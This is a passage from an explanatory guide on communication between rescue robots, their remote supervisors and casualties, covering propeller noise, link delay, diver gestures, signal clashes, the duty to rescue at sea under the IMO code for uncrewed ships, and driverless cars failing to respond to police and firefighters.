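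When rescuers take over, the supervisor should tell them what the person has been told, how they have responded and which instruction they are still following. The supervisor should then stop speaking through the loudspeaker to avoid repeating the paramedics' questions.

### Why speaking and steering may need two people

A craft approaching a swimmer at half a metre per second travels 2 metres while the supervisor speaks a four-second sentence. A supervisor who is choosing words and watching the swimmer's face isn't watching the gap, but may miss a faint reply if they turn their attention to it.

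Field trials support splitting the work. In *Preliminary observation of HRI in robot-assisted medical response*, Murphy, Konyo and colleagues watched a team use a snake-like search robot to help look after a victim. They agreed with earlier work that two people for one robot was appropriate, and found that shared visual information helped the team coordinate. In *Robot-assisted medical reachback*, Riddle, Murphy and Burke used a similar split in a simulated exercise, where medical staff elsewhere assessed a victim through a robot and its operator. Researchers who flew a small uncrewed helicopter close to buildings damaged by Hurricane Katrina needed three people: a pilot, a camera operator and a flight director to watch the whole scene.

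When one operator drives the robot and another speaks to the casualty, the driver should wait for the speaker before moving. The driver announces "forward 5 metres", the speaker tells the casualty and watches for a reaction, and the driver moves only when the speaker says "go". This adds several seconds to each movement, but the speaker may notice that the casualty has an arm in the way.

An emergency dispatcher or a paramedic will often be better at speaking with the person in distress than an employee of the robot's company, as long as they can see what the driver sees and know what the robot can do. If the company has only one person available, that person should put the robot on hold, talk, and then move it without talking.

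### How delay and noise disrupt a conversation

People normally answer each other within a fraction of a second, so a longer silence sounds like a failure to hear. Over a remote link, the silence after a question lasts for:

*latency to the robot + time the person needs to answer + latency back*

Suppose latency is a quarter of a second each way and a cold, exhausted swimmer needs three seconds to answer a question. The supervisor hears nothing for 3.5 seconds. If the supervisor repeats it after 2.5 seconds, the repeat arrives just as the swimmer is about to speak. The swimmer stops to listen, the supervisor again hears nothing, and both may conclude that the link is broken. An on-screen timer showing how long to wait would prevent much of this.

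Sound and pictures can also arrive at different times. If the video lags behind the sound, a nod in answer to "are you hurt?" may appear after the supervisor has asked "can you hold on?" When the link is poor, the supervisor should leave a gap after each answer and repeat back anything important.

Propeller noise makes it much harder for the supervisor to hear the person than for the person to hear the supervisor. If someone 16 metres from a hovering drone shouts at 80 decibels, measured a metre from their mouth, the shout reaches the drone at 56 decibels, because sound loses 6 decibels with each doubling of distance. If the propellers make 90 decibels at the drone's microphone, the supervisor has no chance of hearing the shout. The person can hear the supervisor as long as the drone's loudspeaker is louder than the propellers beside it, because both sounds fade equally with distance.

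A supervisor can often speak through a drone to someone they can't hear. The supervisor should ask for gestures from the start and tell the person why: "I can't hear you, but I can see you." If the two need to have a spoken conversation, the drone can lower a radio and move away.

### When the person cannot hear, understand or answer

In *Interacting with trapped victims using robots*, Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) put a small robot with a camera, screen and two-way sound beside a person playing a trapped victim in a simulated building collapse. A team of trained responders used the robot to assess and monitor the victim. The researchers watched how the responders adapted as the sound and video changed, and identified four ways of communicating. The right-hand column of the table lists possible actions for a supervisor in each case.

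| What works | How to ask |
|---|---|
| Video and sound both ways | Ordinary questions, with the speaker's face on the screen |
| Video from the robot, sound both ways | Spoken questions, with a gesture to confirm the answer |
| Video both ways, no sound | Written words or pictures on the screen, answered by nodding or pointing |
| Video from the robot, no sound | Watch for movement and changes, and try a light or other signal |

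An injury, like a broken microphone, can make a communication channel unusable. A person whose eardrums burst in an explosion needs the robot's screen, and one with dust in their eyes needs its voice. Murphy and colleagues also concluded that these robots need simpler interfaces and should show their state more clearly. A victim who can't tell whether the robot is listening may stop trying to communicate.

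If the person speaks another language, talking louder or longer wastes time. The company can record the six steps in the languages common in its area, and an interpreter can join by telephone. Machine translation is quicker to start, but it lengthens every pause and may get an instruction wrong without the supervisor knowing. It is safest for short questions whose answers the supervisor can check on the video. A nod doesn't mean yes everywhere, so the supervisor should first ask a question with an obvious answer to learn what the person's nod means.

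A person who gives no answer to two clear questions may be unconscious, deaf, frightened or out of earshot. The supervisor should tell the rescuers "no response to voice" rather than "unconscious", which is a guess, and should stop any plan that depends on the person's help, such as floating a rope to them. An occasional short message is still worthwhile in case the person can hear but can't reply.

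### How people have reacted to rescue robots

A robot's movements can reassure or frighten someone before it makes a sound. *Non-facial and non-verbal affective expression in appearance-constrained robots* (Bethel, Bringes and Murphy, 2009) presents an experiment in which 128 participants met two robots that had no faces and didn't look like people. They met the robots in the dark, in a confined space built to resemble a disaster site. The robots ran in either a standard mode or an "emotive" mode that used non-verbal cues.

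The researchers designed those cues using body movement, posture, orientation, colour and sound. They wrote separate recommendations for three distance ranges: contact to 0.46 metres, 0.46 to 1.22 metres, and 1.22 to 3.66 metres. They measured participants' reactions through self-ratings, bodily signals, observed behaviour and interviews.

People were calmer with the emotive robots, and they judged later robots against the first one they had met. Someone in a real collapse will probably meet only one robot, so its first approach matters a great deal. An operator who drives up fast and then slows down may already have lost some of the calming effect.

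The participants weren't injured or afraid for their lives, and being calm doesn't mean a person will follow instructions correctly. Still, approaching gently has little downside when the person isn't in immediate danger. If they are about to go underwater, speed matters more.

Robin Murphy, a rescue roboticist at Texas A&M University, has also worked on the long wait after a robot finds someone. Murphy's *Emergency Informatics and the Survivor Buddy Project* gives a delay of 4 to 10 hours before rescuers physically reach a survivor deep in rubble. For much of that time, the robot may be the survivor's only link to anyone. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that the people who really matter are those trapped more than 20 feet (6 metres) from the surface.

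Murphy and researchers at Stanford and the University of South Florida designed the Survivor Buddy, a robot head with a screen. It would let a survivor hold video calls with responders or family, watch television and listen to music. Responders could also play music with a beat chosen to steady the survivor's breathing or heartbeat. Murphy wanted the survivor to have some control over the situation and expected them to treat the robot as both a link to the outside and a companion.

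The need for a robot companion is real. After one mining accident, trapped miners grew tired of talking to responders and asked for a music player. CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy*, a post by a rescue-robot centre, describes how the problem changed from searching for the Chilean miners to keeping them comfortable once they were found alive. But Murphy's case for the companion rests mainly on such experience and on simulated rescues, and no rescue robot had yet encountered a survivor when Murphy gave the talk.

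Keeping contact for hours also requires planning for battery life. A drone that can hover for 25 minutes needs at least ten flights to cover four hours, so it should leave a radio with the person. An unexplained silence may convince them that everyone has left. If contact has to stop, the supervisor should say when it will resume, for example "I'll speak to you again in ten minutes", and keep to that time.

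### Speech in the DARPA Triage Challenge

Since 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run a competition in which robots find actors and manikins with simulated injuries and judge who needs help first. According to DARPA (2026), the casualties in the later rounds respond to verbal prompts, so a robot can get information by talking to them.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry from the University of Pennsylvania in which a drone finds the casualties and wheeled robots drive up to examine them. Each wheeled robot gives instructions through a loudspeaker and picks up the reply with a directional microphone. Software transcribes the reply, and an AI model judges whether it is coherent and whether the person mentions an injury.

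The robots also ask people to keep still, because movement can mask a heartbeat in the radar signal. The measurements take 10 to 15 seconds. A supervisor who asks the person to nod during that time will spoil the reading, so the robot should finish its questions, ask the person to keep still, and then tell them when they can move again.

The team gives no accuracy figure for the speech system. On its own test images, the team's best method for judging alertness from the eyes was right about 81% of the time, but its best method for detecting severe bleeding was right only 50.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Asking "are you bleeding?" is therefore worth the few seconds it takes, although someone in shock may not know.

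At the 2025 event, this team scored 483 points and the winners scored 728, according to DARPA. Teams earned points for correctly identifying injury components and lost points for wrong answers, so the totals don't measure how well any robot held a conversation.

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set a harder test for the final, scheduled for November 2026. The courses could include smoke, darkness and loud background noise. In one part, the robots had to assess each casualty's alertness, injuries and priority for evacuation. The triage software had to work without human help, and team members could not even confirm or reject its conclusions. A rescue service would want a supervisor to review those conclusions, since a person who hears slurred speech may recognise a problem that the software missed.

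In another part, medics worked alongside the robots. Half the score was for finding and sorting casualties quickly, and the rest was for treatment and evacuation. Keeping a casualty calm or informed earned no points. A robot could therefore score very well without ever telling anyone that help was coming, so a rescue service that buys one should test its communication with casualties separately.

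### Bringing a float or a defibrillator

Drones can also bring something the person needs. In January 2018, lifeguards at Lennox Head in Australia used a drone to drop an inflatable float to two teenagers in heavy surf, who held on to it and reached the beach. This was the easiest case, because both were conscious and strong enough to grip the float.

A patient in cardiac arrest always needs somebody else to use the defibrillator, which can restart the heart with an electric shock. In a Swedish trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, dispatchers sent drones to 72 suspected cardiac arrests, and the drones delivered a defibrillator in 58. In 37 of the 55 cases with arrival times for both, the drone arrived before the ambulance, by a median of just over three minutes. Of those 37 patients, 18 were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of the 18. Two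 of the six received a shock before the ambulance came, and one of those two was alive 30 days later.

The drones were fast enough to help, but most of the defibrillators that arrived first went unused. A bystander alone with the patient has to stop chest compressions to fetch the device. If it lands 15 metres away, walking there and back takes about 20 seconds, and opening it and attaching the pads takes longer.

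The emergency dispatcher, who is usually already on the telephone with the bystander, can help with that last stage by saying when the drone is coming, where the device is and who should fetch it. The drone's loudspeaker should stay silent unless the telephone fails, so that the bystander doesn't get instructions from two people at once.

Before the drone drops a float to a swimmer, the supervisor should say what is about to fall and where: "A float will land on your left. Stay where you are until it's in the water." Once the float has landed, the supervisor should tell the swimmer to hold it. Explaining how to wear it can wait until they have a grip.

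### The duty to assist at sea

Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires every country to make the masters of ships under its flag help people in danger. In *(No) Help in Sight?*, a legal paper from the German Aerospace Center, Halog distinguishes two duties. A master must assist anyone "found at sea in danger of being lost". A master who learns that people elsewhere are in distress must also go to their rescue as fast as possible, as far as can reasonably be expected.

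Both duties apply only as far as the master can act without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. If nobody is on board, only the danger to the ship limits them. It may therefore be harder to justify keeping an uncrewed ship out of rough water than a crewed one.

IMO's safety committee decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). Under Chapter 21 of the Code that IMO adopted in May 2026, a ship should have the rescue plan and crew-free equipment mentioned earlier and also be able to accommodate survivors safely until they reach a place of safety. While on board, survivors should have information, a way to communicate with the remote centre and access to whatever the ship provides for their safety.

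Halog's paper discusses a draft of the Code, in which the provisions on equipment and accommodation were examples of expected performance under the requirement for a plan. The adopted Code usefully makes them separate functional requirements, so a shipping company can't easily treat a good plan as a substitute for a ladder and a shelter.

The chapter covers conversation only briefly and doesn't specify a voice link, a language or how soon the remote centre must answer. California, by contrast, gives staff 30 seconds to answer a rescuer beside a driverless car. The chapter's provision on communication also covers only people already on board. For those still in the water, the company has to rely on the chapter on remote operations, which states that the centre should be able to communicate reliably with third parties, a term that includes people in distress.

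Survivors on an uncrewed ship also face hazards that a crew would warn them about. The fire chapter requires that any use of extinguishing systems take account of people who may be on board, and that a warning be given there before the systems activate. A survivor who has never seen the ship may not know what the alarm means. The remote operator should tell them where to go, and make sure they have gone there, before releasing a gas that could suffocate them.

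The Code excludes government ships on non-commercial service, and governments are only invited to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage. The small rescue craft in the earlier examples would probably fall outside its main scope, even though it is the most likely to meet a swimmer. According to MarineLink, a mandatory version will not take effect before 2032.

### Should uncrewed ships be held to a lower standard?

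Some lawyers argue that little or no rescue work can reasonably be expected of an uncrewed cargo ship, because it has no one to pull a swimmer out or treat them, and may have no food, water, toilets or cabins. This argument fits the wording of Article 98. Such a ship could still report the swimmer's position, relay messages and keep watch until another vessel arrives.

Halog disagrees, arguing that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare, because otherwise a shipowner could avoid the duty to rescue by making rescue impossible. Designers can give an uncrewed ship boarding equipment, an emergency room with food and water, and basic medical supplies, and it can then carry survivors to shore. Halog accepts that the ship can't provide care by trained staff. The remaining objection is largely cost, which Halog considers a poor reason to protect human life less.

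Halog has the better argument about design. What can reasonably be expected depends on the circumstances, but the company chose to build the ship without a ladder. The wording about reasonable expectation is also from the duty to travel to a rescue, so it is a weak excuse for ignoring a swimmer the ship has already found.

The case for a lower standard is stronger for people who can't help themselves. A crew can go down to an unconscious swimmer or haul in someone whose hands are too cold to grip, but a ladder that works without a crew only helps people who can climb it. A powered cradle or a raft low in the water would help more people, but Halog notes that the Code leaves the ship's exact rescue capabilities to the country whose flag it flies. Until that country sets them, two ships could both be said to meet chapter 21 even if only one could recover an exhausted swimmer.

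### Calling someone towards a boat

A swimmer who hears a voice from a boat will probably swim towards it, even uninvited, which is dangerous if the propeller is turning. A craft that has to stay 30 metres away may be using its propeller to hold position. If the swimmer swims towards it at half a metre per second and the drift adds another half metre per second, they reach it in 30 seconds. The NASA drone pilots took longer than that on average to respond, even with an assistant.

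If the craft backs away as its standoff order requires, the swimmer may follow it further from shore and use up their strength. The first words after the announcement should therefore be "stay where you are", and the craft should automatically stop its propeller when the swimmer comes within a set distance.

Telling a swimmer to come closer reduces the gap just as sending the craft in does, so it should require the same authority as releasing the standoff order. The person steering should confirm that the propeller has stopped before the supervisor says anything to the swimmer. The supervisor should then name a specific place, such as "the ladder at the front", because a swimmer told to "come to the boat" could go to the stern.

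In the dark, a swimmer will head for the sound of the loudspeaker, so the designer should put it beside the ladder and well away from the propeller. On a large ship, the ladder may be 100 metres from the stern, and an exhausted swimmer who follows a voice to the wrong end may not have the strength to try again.

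## Fitting the robot's signals to human emergency procedures

A robot keeps signalling after its supervisor stops talking, and people nearby interpret its lights, beeps and movements by the codes they already know. Suppose a robot beeps three times whenever it reverses. In many buildings, three tones and a pause are the signal to evacuate. International rescue teams use three short blasts to order everyone off a collapsed building. On the water, three short blasts mean that a vessel's engines are running astern, which is the only one of these meanings that matches the robot's.

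The robot also has to interpret people's signals. Swimmers, divers, firefighters and police officers rarely consider whether a machine can recognise a gesture or a flare, and driverless cars have repeatedly failed to recognise such signals.

### Robot signals that already mean something else

The table gives one possible clash for each of five common codes.

| Established code | Example | Robot signal that people could mistake for it | Likely consequence |
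|---|---|---|---|
| Distress signals at sea | A foghorn that sounds continuously means "help" | A rescue craft sounds its horn without a break to keep a swimmer away | Other boats rush in, bringing more propellers near the swimmer |
| Divers' hand signals | A raised thumb means "go up" | An underwater robot shows a thumbs-up on its screen for "command received" | The diver ends the dive and leaves the casualty |
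| Evacuation alarms | Three half-second tones and a pause mean "leave the building" | A robot beeps three times when it reverses | People leave, or learn to ignore the real alarm |
| Emergency vehicle lights | Flashing blue, or red and blue, means "make way" | A driverless car flashes a blue lamp to show that it is driving itself | Drivers pull over for it or take it for the police |
| Police gestures | A raised palm means "stop" | A walking robot lifts an arm to keep its balance | A driver brakes in front of an ambulance |

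The international rules for preventing collisions at sea allow distress signals only in distress and forbid any other signal that people could confuse with one. A ban on confusing signals would suit robots everywhere, because people can mistake a robot's signal for an emergency signal even when the two aren't identical. Smoke dims colours, echoes fill the gaps between beeps, and about one man in 12 has difficulty telling red from green.

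In 2023 Mercedes-Benz received permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise marker lights that show when a car is driving itself. Turquoise is a sensible choice because hardly anything else on the road uses it. A steady light is safer than a flashing one, though, because turquoise may look blue through smoke, and drivers might mistake a car with a flashing blue light for a police vehicle.

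Other clashes arise when people from different trades work together. Most people give a thumbs-up to say that all is well, but divers use it to mean "go up". A rescue swimmer without diving training who gives a thumbs-up to a robot that uses the divers' code may send it to the surface, possibly beneath a boat. Similarly, in mountain rescue, people raise both arms in a Y to tell a helicopter crew that they need help. A drone whose software treats two raised arms as an order to back away will leave.

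### Why people follow a robot that guides them badly

Misleading signals are more harmful if people follow a robot even when they have reason to doubt it. An experiment published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology suggested that people do. Each participant followed a robot to a meeting room. For half of them the robot guided badly, entering the wrong room and circling before finding the right one. Once the participant was in the meeting room with the door shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The robot, now lit up as an emergency guide, pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, although the participant could have left by the marked door they had come in through.

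All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it lose its way minutes earlier. The researchers then tried other failures on a few more people. Even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, most of them did not leave the way they had come in.

The experiment can't show how much the earlier failure mattered, because everyone in both groups followed the robot. The participants also knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that somebody had checked the robot. Some of the same researchers found a less alarming result in a virtual maze, where poor guidance cut people's self-reported trust in the robot by 53%, and those who trusted it less tended not to use it again. People in real smoke may be more inclined to follow any guide available, or people at a computer may have more time to think.

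*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, repeats the conclusion that evacuees tend to trust a guide robot too much, but adds that many factors remain unexplored. The team was building a virtual version of the experiments because live ones are hard to run and to make realistic. The paper is therefore not an independent replication.

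Even if the effect is weaker than in the 2016 results, a robot without a known safe way out should switch off anything that looks like guidance, such as arrows, moving strips of light or a pointing arm. Its movement alone may still mislead people. For example, a delivery robot ordered to withdraw from a smoky corridor may lead several people to a charging point in a dead end. Before giving the order, the supervisor should tell them where the robot is going and that they shouldn't follow it.

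### Signals between robots and divers

Researchers have studied signalling most carefully under water, where speech and radio hardly work. According to *By Land, Air, or Sea* (2019), underwater robots most commonly communicate with people through small digital displays. Divers often reply with hand gestures, and some earlier systems had them hold up printed markers like flash cards. A diver has to be close to read a small screen, which is awkward if the robot is supposed to keep its distance.

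A robot can also signal by moving its whole body, which needs no extra hardware. Fulton, Edge and Sattar (2018), in *Robot Communication Via Motion*, designed simulated "body language" for an underwater robot and compared it with flashing coloured lights in a user study. They found that people could learn the movements easily and read them accurately and quickly enough for use. Near a casualty, however, every movement changes the robot's distance from the person, and in a current the diver may not be able to tell which movements are deliberate.

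Lights avoid that difficulty. *HREyes* (Fulton, Prabhu and Sattar, 2022) presents light devices that either play an animation with a set meaning or imitate eyes to show where the robot is looking. People recognised the animations more accurately than earlier light signals, but the systems used different sets of phrases, so the comparison is loose. Showing the direction of gaze could be particularly useful in a rescue because, if the water is clear enough, a diver could see whether the robot was looking at them or at the casualty.

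For signals from diver to robot, Gomez Chavez, Mueller and colleagues (2018) added a grammar to standard diver gestures in *Robust Gesture-Based Communication for Underwater Human-Robot Interaction*. The software rejects sequences that break the grammar, and an underwater tablet gives the diver constant feedback and a chance to abort. In *Understanding Human Motion and Gestures for Underwater Human-Robot Collaboration*, Islam (2018) preferred a simpler system that spares divers from memorising complex rules. A diver under stress will probably remember the simpler system better. But a grammar can catch some misread gestures, because they often produce an invalid sequence, whereas in a simpler system they may produce a valid command.

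Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes in *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction*. They chose seven gestures, including "hold", "surfacing" and "tracking", which makes the robot follow a target. Ten people with no diving experience watched a five-second video of each of six gestures and then reproduced 56 out of 60 correctly. Two other groups of ten learned older gesture sets and reproduced 51 and 39 correctly.

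The robot had more difficulty with the gestures than the people did. Two divers signalled to it in a swimming pool, and in a second set of trials people outside a laboratory tank signalled to the submerged robot. It classified 160 of 186 gestures (86%) correctly. It did worst on a two-handed gesture that means "go to the surface and take off" (the robot can fly), recognising only one of nine attempts. In seven of the nine, the software first detected "surfacing", because people sometimes formed a thumbs-up with one hand before the other hand joined it. Designers therefore have to check the hand shapes people make while forming a gesture, as well as the finished gesture.

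Liu and colleagues then replayed the recordings with three different rules for turning gestures into commands. Under the basic rule, the robot acts on any gesture it detects. Under the stricter second rule, the diver has to give the "hold" gesture first, and the robot accepts one command in the next five seconds. Under the third, the robot also ignores "surfacing" unless it sees the gesture for 0.3 seconds without a break.

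| Rule | Intended command missed | False command between tasks | Wrong command during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any gesture | 12 of 93 | 32 of 91 intervals | Not reported |
| Require "hold" first | 28 of 93 | 7 of 91 intervals | 20 of 93 |
| Require "hold" and a steady "surfacing" | 21 of 93 | Not reported | 11 of 93 |

Requiring "hold" removed most of the false commands but more than doubled the missed ones. In nine of the 16 extra misses, the robot briefly detected "surfacing" just after the diver's "hold" and used up its one permitted command on that detection. The 0.3-second check filtered out all nine of these detections, but it also rejected two genuine "surfacing" gestures and delayed the others by about 0.4 seconds.

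Near a casualty, recognising "hold" matters most, and the robot missed it in seven of 93 attempts. A diver signalling "stop" would have to repeat the gesture about once in every 13 times. The gesture's double use is also risky, because every "hold" makes the robot ready to accept a movement for the next five seconds. Most of the remaining false commands followed a "hold" that the diver hadn't meant to give. A separate gesture for "stop" that never authorises anything would be safer.

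With all the rules in place, the robot carried out 72 of the 93 tasks, or 77%. That might be acceptable for carrying tools, but not for bringing an injured diver to the surface. The tests were also easier than a real emergency because the people were calm and in a pool or beside a tank.

### The July 2026 letter to driverless car developers

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US road safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless cars. He described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

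Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as built but can't do what the situation requires. The letter also rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This is right, because a fleet of several thousand cars will regularly meet fire engines at work, even if any one car seldom does.

NHTSA told developers to put their resources into the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter sets no deadline for cars to recognise flares and no test of whether they do. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency has begun work on national performance standards for driverless vehicles, which might eventually provide such a test. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*,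 the agency had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, as it often does for similar concerns.

The developers have said little publicly. Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and no company appears to have published what it told the regulator at the meetings. Their recalls are more informative. In July, Zoox addressed one of the letter's complaints with a recall that strengthened measures to keep its cars away from fire scenes. In November, Waymo issued a recall over officers who direct traffic by hand.

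### A car that forgot a police officer

On 8 May 2026, two months before the letter, a Waymo approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection seemed clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. This account comes from Waymo's recall filing, as described in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

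The car had recognised the signal and followed it, so better gesture recognition alone would not have prevented the crash. According to TecnoAndroid, the software did not retain the gesture once the officer was out of sight. Waymo's cars have failed in a similar way with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

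How long a robot should remember a signal depends on what the signal permits. Liu's team let their robot keep following a target for three seconds after it last saw the "tracking" gesture. None of the ten tracking tasks stopped early, but short gaps in recognition would have interrupted eight of them without that memory. Three seconds would be far too short for an officer's "stop", because a 16-metre lorry passing at 5 metres per second hides the officer for just over three seconds, and a queue of slow traffic could hide them for half a minute.

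An officer's "stop" should therefore last, like a standoff order, until someone with authority cancels it, while permission to move should lapse within seconds. If the officer is out of sight for a set time, perhaps 20 seconds, the car should stay where it is and alert its remote staff. If the same lorry blocks the staff's view, they need to reach someone at the scene before they release the car.

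The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. On the same day, another Waymo misjudged a different kind of police signal. Highway patrol officers near San Francisco were holding traffic behind their cars while others cleared debris from the freeway. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line only after the officers closed the gap. The officers signalled with the position and speed of their cars, which an update for hand signals at intersections would not necessarily cover.

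Cones and closed lanes also remained a problem after the letter. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. Its remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company had recalled its cars over freeway construction zones earlier in the year and resumed freeway service in the summer. The earlier fix evidently didn't cover every way workers close a lane, so a company shouldn't treat cone recognition as a single ability that it can test once.

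### Hand signals and a fire engine in Austin

Austin's responders had complained about hand signals well before the regulator's letter. At the city's April meeting about the March shooting, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said the fire department had offered to stage practice scenes for Waymo, with hose lines, intersections and firefighters giving hand signals. The company had "yet to take us up on that", he said, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Waymo said it had updated its rules for keeping cars away from major incidents to match or exceed the city's request for a radius of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) for at least an hour. Cars already inside that zone would still have to recognise firefighters' hand signals.

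In a later encounter, on 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo was in the way of an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its siren and lights on. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed the standoff. The evidence is weak, because the account comes from a short summary by AutoSpies, a website that collects car news. The summary includes no statement from the fire department or Waymo and doesn't give the length of the standoff.

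Without the car's own record, nobody can tell whether it missed the siren or recognised it but could find nowhere to go. If it missed the siren, the company has to improve detection, but if it was stuck, its remote staff needed to find it a way out and the firefighters needed to know that it was stuck. With a sign on the car reading "siren detected, no clear route", the engine's driver would have known to stop waiting and call the company.

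### Checking the signals before they clash

A company can look for such problems before its robots go to work, and a supervisor can repeat a short version of the check at the scene:

1. List the signals in force at the site.
2. Remove any robot signal that clashes with them.
3. Make the robot acknowledge each signal that it recognises.
4. Make its silence safe.
5. Tell rescuers what its lights mean.

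The list of signals should come from the people who use them, since written codes leave out local habits such as a beach's own whistle calls. It also has to include objects that act as signals, such as a hose across a road, a row of cones or a fire engine parked at an angle, all of which mean "don't come through". At a scene the robot has never visited, the supervisor can ask the commander which sounds and lights mean "get out" and which mean "keep quiet".

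To remove clashes, the company should first ask whether the robot needs each sound or light. A delivery robot can stay silent when it finishes a job. If it has to warn people that it is reversing, it can use a hiss instead of beeps. The designer should also consider how an incomplete signal will sound or look. Four beeps may sound like three if a siren drowns one out, and a strip of lights with a few dead lamps may look like an arrow.

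The robot's acknowledgement should name the signal it recognised, for example by showing "stop: police officer" on a lit panel. A flash of the headlights doesn't show which signal the robot recognised, which may be the wrong one, and many drivers and pedestrians take flashing headlights to mean "go ahead". The robot should obey a "stop" signal before acknowledging it. It should acknowledge a "come forward" signal a second or two before moving, so that the person can stop it if it has misunderstood.

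Acknowledgement matters even for a robot that usually reads signals correctly. If a robot misses one "stop" in 13, as in the diver trials, and the person repeats the signal when no acknowledgement comes, both attempts would fail only about once in 180 times. This assumes the failures are unrelated, which is optimistic in cloudy water. The robot also keeps approaching while the person repeats the signal. At half a metre per second and three seconds per attempt, it travels 4.5 metres during three attempts, so it has to begin looking for signals well outside its standoff distance.

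A robot can't report a signal it never detected, so its silence needs an agreed meaning. For a driverless car, the rule could be that if it doesn't acknowledge a signal within five seconds, rescuers assume it hasn't understood, stay out of its path, and call the company or take the controls.

Silence can also come from a flat battery or a broken lamp, so no one should have to take a missing signal to mean "safe". If a rescue craft shows a red lamp while its propeller turns and the bulb burns out, a swimmer will think it is safe to approach. The lamp should come on only when the craft has locked its propeller. A lit sign beside the ladder that reads "propeller off" would be clearer than a green lamp, because boats already carry a green light on the starboard side. If the sign fails, the swimmer waits, which can also be dangerous, so the supervisor then has to tell the swimmer by voice when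 the propeller is off.

Rescuers need the lights to show whether the robot might move and whether a person is watching through it. A company can explain its lights in the interaction plan and in training. Waymo offers first responders free online instruction and in-person sessions, according to GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices. Unlike that training, the practice scenes that Austin's firefighters offered would also have helped prepare the cars for encounters with rescuers.

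Training can't reach everyone. In a large emergency, crews come from other towns, and some will never have seen the robot. The company should therefore print the meaning of each light beside the lamp, in letters that a firefighter can read by torchlight from outside the robot's path.

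## Testing the arrangement and reviewing incidents

A company can find out in a minute whether a firefighter can read a label by torchlight. Testing the whole arrangement takes much longer, because the robot, the link, the supervisor and the rescuers can each do their part properly and still fail together. A practical sequence has five stages:

1. A hazard analysis on paper, to find the orders and silences that could hurt someone.
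2. Simulation, to try those cases many times with nobody at risk.
3. Drills with the supervisors and rescuers who will do the work.
4. Limited use, in a small area and with extra protection.
5. A review of every incident and near miss, which adds new cases to the hazard analysis.

Later stages of testing cost more and put people nearer to a moving robot, so it is better to find faults early. Under IMO's Code for autonomous ships, testing should include detailed simulation, then tests of single components, of components working together and of the whole system. Remote operators should also take an active part in "real-case scenarios" before the ship gets its certificates. The provision doesn't mention lifeboat crews, but a company should invite them too.

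### Finding the hazards of stepping in

Safety engineers have usually looked for hazards in the machine and paid less attention to the people supervising it. *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Vierhauser, Al Islam and colleagues, 2021) tries to correct this for small drones. The team, mostly at the University of Notre Dame, started from known drone hazards. For each one, they identified the "human interaction points", the contributing factors and possible remedies, and they arranged the results as hazard trees.

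The researchers compared the trees with recent drone incidents and asked six experts to use the trees to find hazards in planned drone flights. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped people think about safety. However, the group of experts was small, and the study didn't test whether drones designed with the trees hurt fewer people.

In the Notre Dame group's earlier requirements model, Agrawal and colleagues list 17 questions for designers to ask about a mission. The questions about commands cover when a person should intervene, what prompts the intervention, what information the command has to contain and how the drone should respond. In their example, a drone tracking someone runs low on battery and starts choosing another drone to take over. If the operator picks a different one, the software has to give that drone the job and suspend the first drone's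 search for a replacement, so that the operator's decision and the software's don't both take effect.

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. IMO's Code also lists this method as a reference for risk assessment. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause harm if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it last too long or end too soon.

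Johnson and colleagues studied an arrangement in which an operator approves or rejects plans for several drones, and found 130 ways it could go wrong. In one, a plan becomes urgent after the request has appeared, and nothing alerts the operator. In another, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one.

### Ordering "hold" while the robot is withdrawing

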